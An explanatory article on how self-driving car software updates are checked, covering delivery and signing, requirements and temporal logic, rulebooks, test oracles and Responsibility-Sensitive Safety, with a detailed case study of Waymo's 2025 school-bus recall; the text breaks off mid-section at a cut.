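# Checking that a self-driving car's software update does what it is meant to do

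## What a software update changes in a self-driving car, and what checking it means

In a self-driving car, software uses sensors to observe the road and works out how to steer, brake and accelerate. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, within set conditions, without a human driver. Makers keep changing the software after the car is on the road. They send new versions wirelessly as over-the-air (OTA) updates, which the car installs without a workshop visit. A release is a fixed version of the software that the maker has approved for road use, and before approval it is called a release candidate.

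Conventional cars were nearly finished when they left the factory. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) explained that automated cars need updates afterwards because traffic signs and rules change, engineers find errors and security holes, and makers want the cars to drive better and more comfortably. They also warned that fixing an error or adding a function can have side effects on functions that engineers have already proven. Engineers therefore need to check more than the part that changed.

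### The driving task as a chain

*Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) divides the software into four parts, as most engineers do. Perception turns raw readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Planning chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and control converts the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration.

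Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a parked van. Perception locates both, prediction estimates a high chance that the cyclist will swing out, planning sets a trajectory that slows the car and leaves room, and control applies the brakes. An error in an early step carries into the later ones, since the planner can only leave room for a cyclist whom perception has detected. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software on 105 driverless cars because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke near emergency scenes, according to the recall report published by the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (2026).

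Programmers write some of this software by hand as explicit rules, such as stopping at the line when the light is red. Other parts are neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting a very large number of internal values until the outputs match examples of what they want. Nobody can write down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so perception was an early candidate for machine learning. In its early years Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, used many small specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. It has since moved to fewer, larger ones, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

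Some developers have merged the whole chain into a single "end-to-end" network, which takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among them.

Waymo's design falls between separate programs for each task and a single end-to-end model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses the sensor readings for quick reactions and another, a model trained on images and language, for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. Both feed a learned decoder that predicts how others will move and generates the car's trajectories, so prediction and planning are no longer separate programs. Engineers can train the whole system jointly, but it still outputs objects, their attributes, and the layout of the road as intermediate results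 that a person or another program can inspect. A separate component on the car then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

People disagree about how much these designs differ. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says it is a great exaggeration to describe Waymo's system as a pile of handwritten rules. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that purely end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety bar at its scale. That view also suits Waymo's interests, since the company has a long head start.

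Reviewers can read a change to handwritten code line by line. Retraining a network may change values throughout it, and reviewers can't tell from the new values how the car will drive, so they have to run the network and watch. Being able to inspect intermediate results helps a good deal, because an engineer can then find out whether the car failed to detect a bus or detected it and planned badly.

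### Driverless cars and driver assistance

Much of what the public calls self-driving is driver assistance. The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 vehicle handles all the driving within specific areas or conditions and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself make up its operational design domain (ODD). Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4.

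Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), despite its name, is Level 2. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. In *Article 39*, the safety evidence for its request to be exempted from certain European rules, Tesla points out that a system's level expresses how the maker intends to divide responsibility between driver and system, not the system's technical ability. The same network could in principle run in a car that needs a supervising driver or in one that doesn't.

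The claim a maker has to support differs greatly between levels of automation. Up to Level 2, as Marko and colleagues note, the human driver is responsible even when the car leaves its ODD or meets a situation nobody tested. At higher levels, that responsibility falls on the vehicle. A Level 4 update therefore has to be safe with nobody at the wheel, whereas a Level 2 update has to be safe with an attentive driver. Tesla itself lists the driver's ability to take over among the causes of its low collision figures. Those figures are evidence about the driver and car working together, and conclusions about the car alone need further argument.

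### From a change to an installed release

An update often begins with a piece of bad driving. At Waymo, an automated evaluator called the Critic flags poor behaviour in the driving logs. Better alternatives to that behaviour become training data, the retrained software goes through simulation, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked. The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same model, which makes development efficient but means that a blind spot in that model could appear in all three. Waymo says that a good Critic keeps the driving software from "grading its own homework", but this is true only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

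Waymo's full models are too large for the car's computer, so engineers train smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large ones do. The student models are the ones that drive the car, so any test that counts toward a release has to run on them.

One update usually carries several changes. After Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with freeway construction zones, the company's remedy helped the cars recognize these zones, gave the zones more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and lowered a car's speed when it might be in one. The same software also changed the response to emergency vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* lists new parking behaviour in Tesla's version 14.3, along with changes to emergency-vehicle responses and the handling of rare cases.

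The next step is the build. Bhattacharjee and Shi argue that code, trained models, detailed maps, sensor calibrations and driving policies should be in a single release, which the car installs completely or not at all. Otherwise a new planner might need information that the old map does not contain.

Engineers then test the candidate in layers. Small automatic tests and code analysis catch simple errors. Replay feeds recorded sensor data to the new software and compares its outputs with the old software's. Simulation runs the new software through many invented traffic situations, and in "shadow mode" it runs on a real car without controlling the car. At Waymo, the candidate then goes to a readiness review. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that safety-relevant updates get the same kind of analysis as the original decision to put driverless cars on the road.

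After approval, the maker cryptographically signs the update package and sends it out. To save bandwidth, it may send only the differences from the old version. The car downloads the package in the background but installs it only when parked and sufficiently charged. It checks the signature, confirms that the package suits its hardware, and writes the new software to an inactive part of its storage, leaving the old version in place. It then switches to the new version, and can switch back if something goes wrong. Makers commonly update a few cars first and add more if monitoring shows no problems, which is called a staged rollout.

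Records for Waymo and Tesla are consistent with software updates every few weeks, but neither establishes how often they happen. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, gives dates for two updates. A release of 20 August 2025 reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, and an urgent fix went out to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo describes the fix as falling outside its "normal software release cadence" but does not say what that cadence is, and other releases may have come in between. Teslascope's *Software Updates*, an unofficial tracker, recorded Tesla cars receiving at least ten software builds in one month of 2026, though no single car need have received them all. These builds contained five successive versions of the driving software for Tesla's newer computer.

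Bhattacharjee and Shi think frequent updates are safer than large, rare ones. A large, rare release delays safety fixes and combines so many changes that engineers struggle to find the one that caused a problem. But with frequent updates, the checking has to start again each time.

### The right software, and software that drives right

When a maker says it has "verified" an update, it may mean only that the correct files arrived. Cryptography is a very good way to check this. The maker runs the package through a hash function, which reduces it to a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if even one bit of the package changes. The maker then computes a signature from the fingerprint and a secret key. The car recomputes the fingerprint from the files it received and uses its copy of the matching public key to test whether the signature fits.

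If the signature matches the package, the car has the package that the maker signed, unless someone has stolen the secret key or tampered with the part of the car that checks the signature. Makers also protect that part, using tamper-resistant chips for the keys and "secure boot", which prevents software without a valid signature from starting. These safeguards matter because an attacker who could install a false update might gain control of the steering.

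Checks on an update's delivery don't show how the software drives. A package with a dangerous planner can still have a valid signature. In its recall report to NHTSA covering the August 2025 release, Waymo put the share of affected vehicles with the defect at 100 per cent. Delivery had worked, and the cars were running the software that Waymo had approved, but that software contained the defect. The compatibility checks that a car makes before installation are a little more informative, since they can catch a mismatched map or a model that responds too slowly, but they too fall well short of showing that the car will behave properly in traffic.

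### Goals, requirements, verification and validation

Before anyone can check whether a release drives as intended, someone has to say what was intended. A goal is what people want from the car, usually in broad terms, such as not endangering children getting off a school bus. A requirement is a written statement of what the system must do, precise enough to check. Verification checks whether the system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether a system that meets them also serves the goal.

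Suppose a requirement reads, "When a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, the car must stop before reaching it." Testers run a thousand simulated encounters and the car stops in every one, so the software passes verification. But two seconds after stopping, the car drives past the bus while its lights are still flashing and children are crossing. This meets the requirement, which doesn't specify how long the car must wait. Only validation, which checks whether the driving fulfills the purpose of the rule, exposes the problem.

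The requirement should also include staying put until the bus has switched off its lights and folded in its stop arm. The Texas law cited by the NTSB already covers this by requiring drivers to "stop or remain stopped". With this addition, the same driving would fail verification. In 2025, cars running a Waymo release did set off too early beside stopped school buses, although Waymo reported that the cause was a change in how the software predicted the behaviour of others.

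Waymo's published approval method provides for both kinds of check. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, attach explicit, measurable test items to every requirement, and verification is complete when the system passes them. They also translate the rules of the road into testable requirements. A separate procedure compares the behaviour engineers intend with the behaviour they observe or simulate, to find missing or incomplete requirements. This procedure comes closest to validation as defined here, and it depends on people recognising when behaviour is wrong even though no written rule forbids it.

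Ebert and Weyrich (2019) observe that safety requirements, which state what the car must never do, are usually implied and left out of the specification. Marko and colleagues add that no description of an operational design domain (ODD) can list everything a car might meet, since anything physically possible can happen on a road. Written requirements are still useful. A rule about when to stop applies to an end-to-end network as much as to handwritten code, because it concerns what the car does and not how the software arrives at it. But passing every test shows only that the car met the written requirements in the situations tested.

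The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough, as Axios reported in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Developers don't share a pass mark either. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, found that acceptance rests on a mixture of requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement. A maker can therefore have a valid signature for a new release, a long list of passed tests, millions of miles driven by earlier versions and a committee's approval. What in this evidence would justify saying that the new version implements its goals?

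## How one Waymo release came to pass stopped school buses

Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 made its cars set off too early beside stopped school buses. Outsiders could follow much of what happened because Waymo had to tell NHTSA what had gone wrong, the school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses, and two federal agencies investigated.

### From a new prediction to a moving car

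An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on the driver's side, while children get on or off. All 50 states require other vehicles to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Community Impact explained that in Texas the rule applies to traffic in both directions unless the bus is on the far side of a divided highway. Waymo's engineers knew the rule, and the software partly followed it, since the cars slowed or stopped for the bus before passing it.

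In the recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo traced this to two parts of the software. An older feature keeps the car from holding up "priority vehicles", a class that includes public buses and school buses. The August release kept that feature but changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The error then arose in this order:

1. The car meets a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and slows or stops.
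2. The prediction software estimates what the bus and other nearby vehicles are about to do.
3. From these estimates, the older feature works out whether the car is in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. With the new prediction method, the result is sometimes yes, even though the car is standing where the law requires it to stand.
5. The software ranks clearing the way above staying put, and the car drives on while the bus's signals are still active.

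Waymo did not tell NHTSA in that report what the new method had predicted about the buses. It may have given a higher chance that the bus was about to pull away, which would make a car waiting in front of it look like an obstruction. Either way, the engineers had changed one feature and a different one set the car moving. An engineer who tested only the new predictions might have found them better than the old ones and still have missed their effect on a feature that relied on them. This was a regression, meaning that the new version mishandled a situation that the old version had handled correctly.

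Waymo's remedy changed the ranking in the last step, so that clearing the way for another vehicle no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This is a sensible place for the repair, because the car should now stay where it is even if its predictions are wrong again. But the new ranking doesn't help if the car fails to recognise that the signals are active. The update also included other improvements to driving around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

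### From the first known event to the recall

On 22 September, soon after the release went out broadly, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring and later classed it as the first known case of the fault.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children who were getting off. A media report of this event led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October, described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo may have been describing the same event, although it wrote that its car slowed and NHTSA wrote that the car stopped. NHTSA had only this one report, but because Waymo's cars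 were driving about two million miles a week, it thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

By then, Waymo's engineers were investigating a rise in how often their cars passed buses with the stop arm out. They found the cause in October. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the urgent fix, or hotfix, and began a comparative analysis of how dangerous the behaviour was. Waymo installed the hotfix in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". It did not describe that validation in the recall report.

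At the rate NHTSA gave, the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles between mid-September and the start of the repair. Waymo knew of 12 traffic tickets that it could tie to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions. A fault that appears so rarely per mile is hard to find by test driving before a release.

Waymo repaired the cars before it filed a formal recall. On 24 November, the director of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a suitable fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board took up the question on 2 December, also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car had received the new software. The recall covered the 3,067 vehicles that had run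 the affected software, whether or not they had passed a stopped school bus.

### What Austin's buses recorded

The Austin school district learned of the problem from the cameras on its buses. It had them installed on all 519 buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. When a camera captures a possible offence, the footage goes automatically to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff pick out the cases they think are genuine. The district's police then decide whether the driver broke the law and, if so, mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, their assistant chief, Travis Pickford, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. No bus driver had reported Waymo's cars to the police. The district reviewed its footage because of the Atlanta event,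 Pickford said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

The review found 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo had written to the district on 5 November, and the district took the letter as an assurance that software updates were already in place to solve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), pointing out that five of the 19 violations had come after Waymo's letter. In one of the five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

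The assurance came too early, but those five violations don't establish that the repaired software was at fault. Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, so any of the five cars may still have been running the old software.

An unfinished rollout cannot explain the later violations. Community Impact reported that Waymo told the district on 17 November that the fix was complete, and that it received its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December. According to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, a Waymo appeared to slow without fully stopping on 19 December while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

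The violations became less frequent. The first 19 came at about 1.5 a week, and the next five came over roughly two months, or about 0.6 a week. That period includes the winter holidays, when school buses don't run, so the real fall was smaller. The numbers are also small, and a proper comparison would require the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period. The figures are at least consistent with Waymo's statement to The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

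Waymo counted 12 citations that it attributed to one particular fault. Over nearly the same months, Austin's school district counted every illegal pass of its buses, whatever the cause, and found 19. At least seven of those 19 violations are therefore not included in Waymo's figure. Some may have happened before the August release reached most cars, and others may have had a different cause.

Other signs suggest that cars had passed buses before August. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases in a count that began in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo's engineers had been studying an increase in such events, which implies that some had happened earlier. The August release made an existing problem worse by adding a new way for it to happen.

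In early December the district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". If so, its engineers were by then working on how the cars recognise a bus's signals, a separate problem from how the software weighs staying stopped against clearing the way. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said two or three more violations followed the session.

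The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused because it disagreed with the district's view of the risk and believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers do often pass stopped buses illegally. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so the human and Waymo totals can't be compared without knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for its data for that comparison in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

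Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people who get a ticket tend not to offend again, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket can change one person's habits straight away, but a fault in Waymo's software stays in every car that runs it until engineers find the cause and send out a new release. The advantage of shared software is that one good repair reaches the whole fleet.

### The remote assistant's answer

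One of the violations after the recall had a cause outside the car. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, published in March. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

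The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service whose staff give driverless cars information or advice from elsewhere. While the car waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind the Waymo followed. There were no collisions. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

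This account does not involve the fault from the recall. The car stopped, stayed in place while other vehicles passed, and sent the right question to a human assistant, who wrongly answered that there was no school bus with active signals. Waymo's repair could hardly have prevented this, because it keeps the car in place for such a bus, and the car had been told there was none. In its March account, the NTSB did not explain the assistant's mistake, and it had not yet determined a probable cause.

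Testing the car's onboard software alone would not be enough to catch this kind of failure. If engineers simulate the scene with an assistant who always answers correctly, the car waits for the bus every time and the release passes. On the road, the outcome also depends on how Waymo words the question, what the assistant can see, how quickly the assistant must answer and how much weight the software gives the answer. For instance, it may be unwise to let one person's "No" send a car past a bus it has already stopped for.

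NHTSA had defined the system under investigation broadly enough to include all this. In its information request, sent six weeks before the Oltorf Street event, the agency included any software, hardware or data "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving. It asked what criteria the car or the assistant uses to decide that the car may proceed past a stopped school bus, and how Waymo changes the interface the assistants use. A change to that interface could alter how the cars drive even if the software on board stays the same.

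The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). The investigation also covers other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. The agency later looked into another incident, on 25 March, when children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026).

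### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). This figure again counts the vehicles under examination, whether or not they passed a bus. NHTSA opened the query because "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy, according to the filing quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency will also try to find out what caused the later incidents.

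A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but the fix could still have made the cars much less likely to pass a stopped bus, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release had been in broad use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year later. Judging the fix would require the number of incidents before and after it, and the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on a reading of the filing, reports that NHTSA kept its total confidential.

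The district's own figures to mid-January show the opposite pattern, with 19 violations before the repair was complete and five afterwards. NHTSA must have been using a different set of incidents. Bot Mutiny found that NHTSA's public summary lists only eight citations from Austin. The rest may include later events, incidents in other cities or cases that Waymo reported itself.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that is right, it is a marked change from the previous autumn, when Austin alone recorded more than one violation a week, though the period since March includes the summer holidays. A citation also depends on a camera catching the car and on police agreeing that it broke the law, so the lack of citations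 is better evidence in Austin, where every bus has a camera, than in cities where fewer buses have one.

Waymo may well have removed the cause it described in the recall report. Nothing published about the later incidents contradicts this, and the one the NTSB has described in detail happened for another reason. But the district wanted to know whether the cars would still pass its buses, and to answer that, Waymo also had to rule out other causes. When it filed the recall, it could tie only 12 citations to the fault, while Austin had already reported 20 violations. That gap was a good reason to look for other causes before telling anyone the problem was solved.

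## Writing the goal down: requirements for driving

A specification is the full set of requirements that engineers write for a system. The requirements are meant to capture a goal, such as keeping children safe around school buses, but a car can meet them without achieving that goal. The imagined car that stopped for a school bus and drove on two seconds later met its requirement but didn't keep children safe. A car can also break a requirement while doing what anyone would want, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist.

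When a maker reports that a release passed all its tests, we can conclude that the release implements the goal only if three conditions hold. The requirements have to be complete, so that any driving that meets them all also serves the goal. They can't conflict, because no car can obey two requirements that demand opposite things at once. And a person or program has to judge correctly whether a piece of driving passed.

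### From "reasonable" to something a computer can check

Legislators wrote traffic law for people and left much of it to the driver's judgement. Many American states, for instance, forbid drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is reasonable and prudent. A court can apply that wording after a crash, but engineers writing a test program have to replace it with a number that the program can check the car's following distance against.

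Suppose an engineer borrows the driving-school advice to stay two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The time gap, h, is the distance to that vehicle divided by the car's own speed. In words, the requirement is: "At every moment, the time gap is at least two seconds." Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, makes this exact. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", and F[0,5] means "at some moment within the next five seconds". The requirement becomes:

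G (h ≥ 2)

A computer can check this formula against any recorded or simulated drive. The check can give a simple pass or fail, but engineers often also compute a robustness value, which measures by how much the drive met or missed the requirement. For h ≥ 2, the robustness at one moment is h − 2. For G, it is the smallest value over the whole drive, and for F[0,5] it is the largest value in the next five seconds. If an old release scores 0.9 in some scene and its replacement scores 0.1, both pass, but engineers can see that the new release came closer to failing, which they couldn't see from the pass-or-fail results alone.

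Now suppose another car cuts in. The time gap, measured once a second, goes 2.6, 2.5, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1, 2.3 and then stays at 2.3. The smallest reading is 1.2, so the robustness is −0.8 and the drive fails by 0.8 seconds. But the car did nothing wrong. It lost its gap to another driver and restored it promptly. The engineer might therefore allow five seconds for recovery:

G F[0,5] (h ≥ 2)

This requires that whenever the gap is below two seconds, it must return to at least two seconds within five seconds. The same drive now has a robustness of 0.3 and passes. But a car that tailgates at half a second for four seconds at a time also passes, as long as it keeps dropping back to two seconds. This flaw is worse than the one the engineer fixed. A better version would have to take account of who caused the short gap.

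Temporal logic makes a requirement precise, but a precise requirement can still be the wrong one. Someone has to think of the tailgating car before anyone can write a requirement against it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains that because no description of the road can list everything, the requirements are incomplete, and so is the testing based on them. The premise of completeness is therefore never strictly true of driving on public roads. Makers can still get closer to completeness, especially with broad requirements that also apply to situations nobody listed.

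### When requirements conflict

In Waymo's school bus fault, two sensible aims conflicted, and keeping out of the way of buses wrongly took priority over staying stopped beside them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars to handle such conflicts.

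In their scheme, a rule is a function that takes a whole course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road, and returns a number for how badly the car breaks the rule. Zero means full compliance. The rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could return the length of time the car spends above the limit. If it returned 1 for any speeding at all, a car that had to speed briefly would score no better by slowing down again. The scores are meant to define what the car should do when every available option breaks a rule.

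A rulebook is a set of such rules ranked by priority, though some pairs may be left unranked. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks a higher-ranked rule less badly.

Suppose a car is standing in front of a school bus with active signals. If it stays, it scores 0 on "stay stopped" and perhaps 20 on "do not impede", for holding up the bus for twenty seconds. If it drives on, it scores 1 on "stay stopped" and 0 on "do not impede". When "stay stopped" ranks higher, staying is better no matter how long the bus has to wait. With the opposite ranking, driving on is better. If the rulebook doesn't rank the two rules, neither option is better and the planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues leave some pairs unranked on purpose, to give developers freedom over details that don't matter. But a pair could also be unranked because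 nobody realised that the two rules could clash.

A correct ranking also needs correct inputs. In Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones, according to the report published by NHTSA, the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the zone, or both. Engineers can fix the first problem by changing the order of the rules, but the second needs better perception, because a car can't apply a rule about construction zones if it hasn't detected one.

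Some rankings are moral choices. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake before impact. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which made the impact harder but kept the car from being at fault. Censi and colleagues think regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, after public debate.

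Censi and colleagues also proved that developers can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the very bottom without reversing any of the rulebook's existing preferences. Adding a rule anywhere else may reverse some. But a new safety rule usually belongs near the top, and Waymo's school bus repair reversed an existing priority. Engineers who make changes like these can't assume that the car will still make the choices they tested before. The number of rules makes this harder. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200.

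### Judging whether the car did the right thing

Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever determines whether a program's output is correct. Arithmetic is the oracle for a program that adds numbers, but driving often has no oracle that convenient, a difficulty known as the test oracle problem. For example, when the traffic lights at a junction have failed, a man in a reflective vest waving at the car may be a police officer, a road worker or a helpful passer-by, and he may be waving at someone else. If nobody has labelled this scene with the right response, testers can run the new release through it and still not know whether it passed.

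A written requirement can serve as an oracle, and a computer can apply it to millions of drives. But the check needs an accurate record of what was around the car. A simulation provides the true position of every object. On the road, the record usually comes from the car's own sensors, and if the software failed to detect an officer, the log may not include one. A check for "stop when an officer signals" would then find no violation. The cameras on Austin's buses were valuable partly because they didn't depend on what Waymo's cars had detected.

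Human reviewers can judge scenes that no requirement covers, though they are slow and don't always agree. They also need to know what to look for. In its investigation of Waymo, NHTSA divided "passing a school bus" into four cases: passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, is loading or unloading, is finishing, or has its stop arm out at any time. Anyone can tell from clear video whether a stop arm was out, but deciding whether a bus was preparing to load takes more judgement, and two careful reviewers could reach different counts.

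Testers can also use the previous release as an oracle, running both versions through the same scenes and looking at every difference. Since an update is meant to change the driving, they still have to decide which differences are improvements, and this comparison won't reveal a mistake that both versions make. Makers can use a trained evaluator such as Waymo's Critic for some of this work, but then they need a reason to trust it in scenes unlike its training examples.

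Testers can also use metamorphic testing, which doesn't require them to label the right response to each scene. They run the software through a scene twice, changing something that shouldn't matter, and check that the behaviour stays the same. For example, a car that stops for a yellow school bus should still stop if the bus is dirty. If it stops in only one run, at least one response is wrong. The method can't detect a mistake the car makes in both runs, and testers have to choose a useful change to try.

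### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The fullest attempt to define safe driving mathematically was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

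"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" requires that a car never cause an accident, and that it be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It doesn't require that the car never be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop the vehicles around it from hitting it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is not to drive. The paper puts the requirement into five rules and sets out to turn them into formulas: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when others haven't given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The rules and formulas don't depend on how the driving software works, so a maker can apply them to each new release, even one with an entirely new planner.

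The first rule becomes a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the car's response time. The car may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the assumed maximum braking of the vehicle ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

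Suppose a car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the car covers 10 metres at its original speed plus 0.25 metres from accelerating, and it reaches 21 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 21² / 8, or about 55.1 metres. The lead vehicle stops in 20² / 16, or 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. At 20 m/s this is a gap of almost exactly two seconds, so in this case the formula matches the two-second rule taught in driving schools.

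RSS deals with cut-ins better than the two-second requirement did. When the distance falls below the minimum, the car has to make a "proper response" by braking at b or harder after the response time, until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Tailgating for four seconds would break this rule. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly is responsible for the danger.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, on a single-lane road, a car that always responds properly never hits the vehicle ahead, as long as that vehicle doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Before any collision, the distance between them would have to fall to the safe minimum. If the car responds properly from then on, the two vehicles are closest either when the response begins or once both have stopped, and the formula leaves enough room in both cases. Once the distance is safe again, the same argument applies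 to the next dangerous moment, so the proof covers a drive of any length.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) states the general form of this guarantee: if the car starts its proper response while the safety condition is true, there will be no collision. A large part of the model's appeal is that the car can check this condition at any instant, because it uses only current values, such as speeds and distances. But *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, points out that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about what other vehicles will do.

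The required distance depends heavily on these assumptions, as changing one at a time in the example shows:

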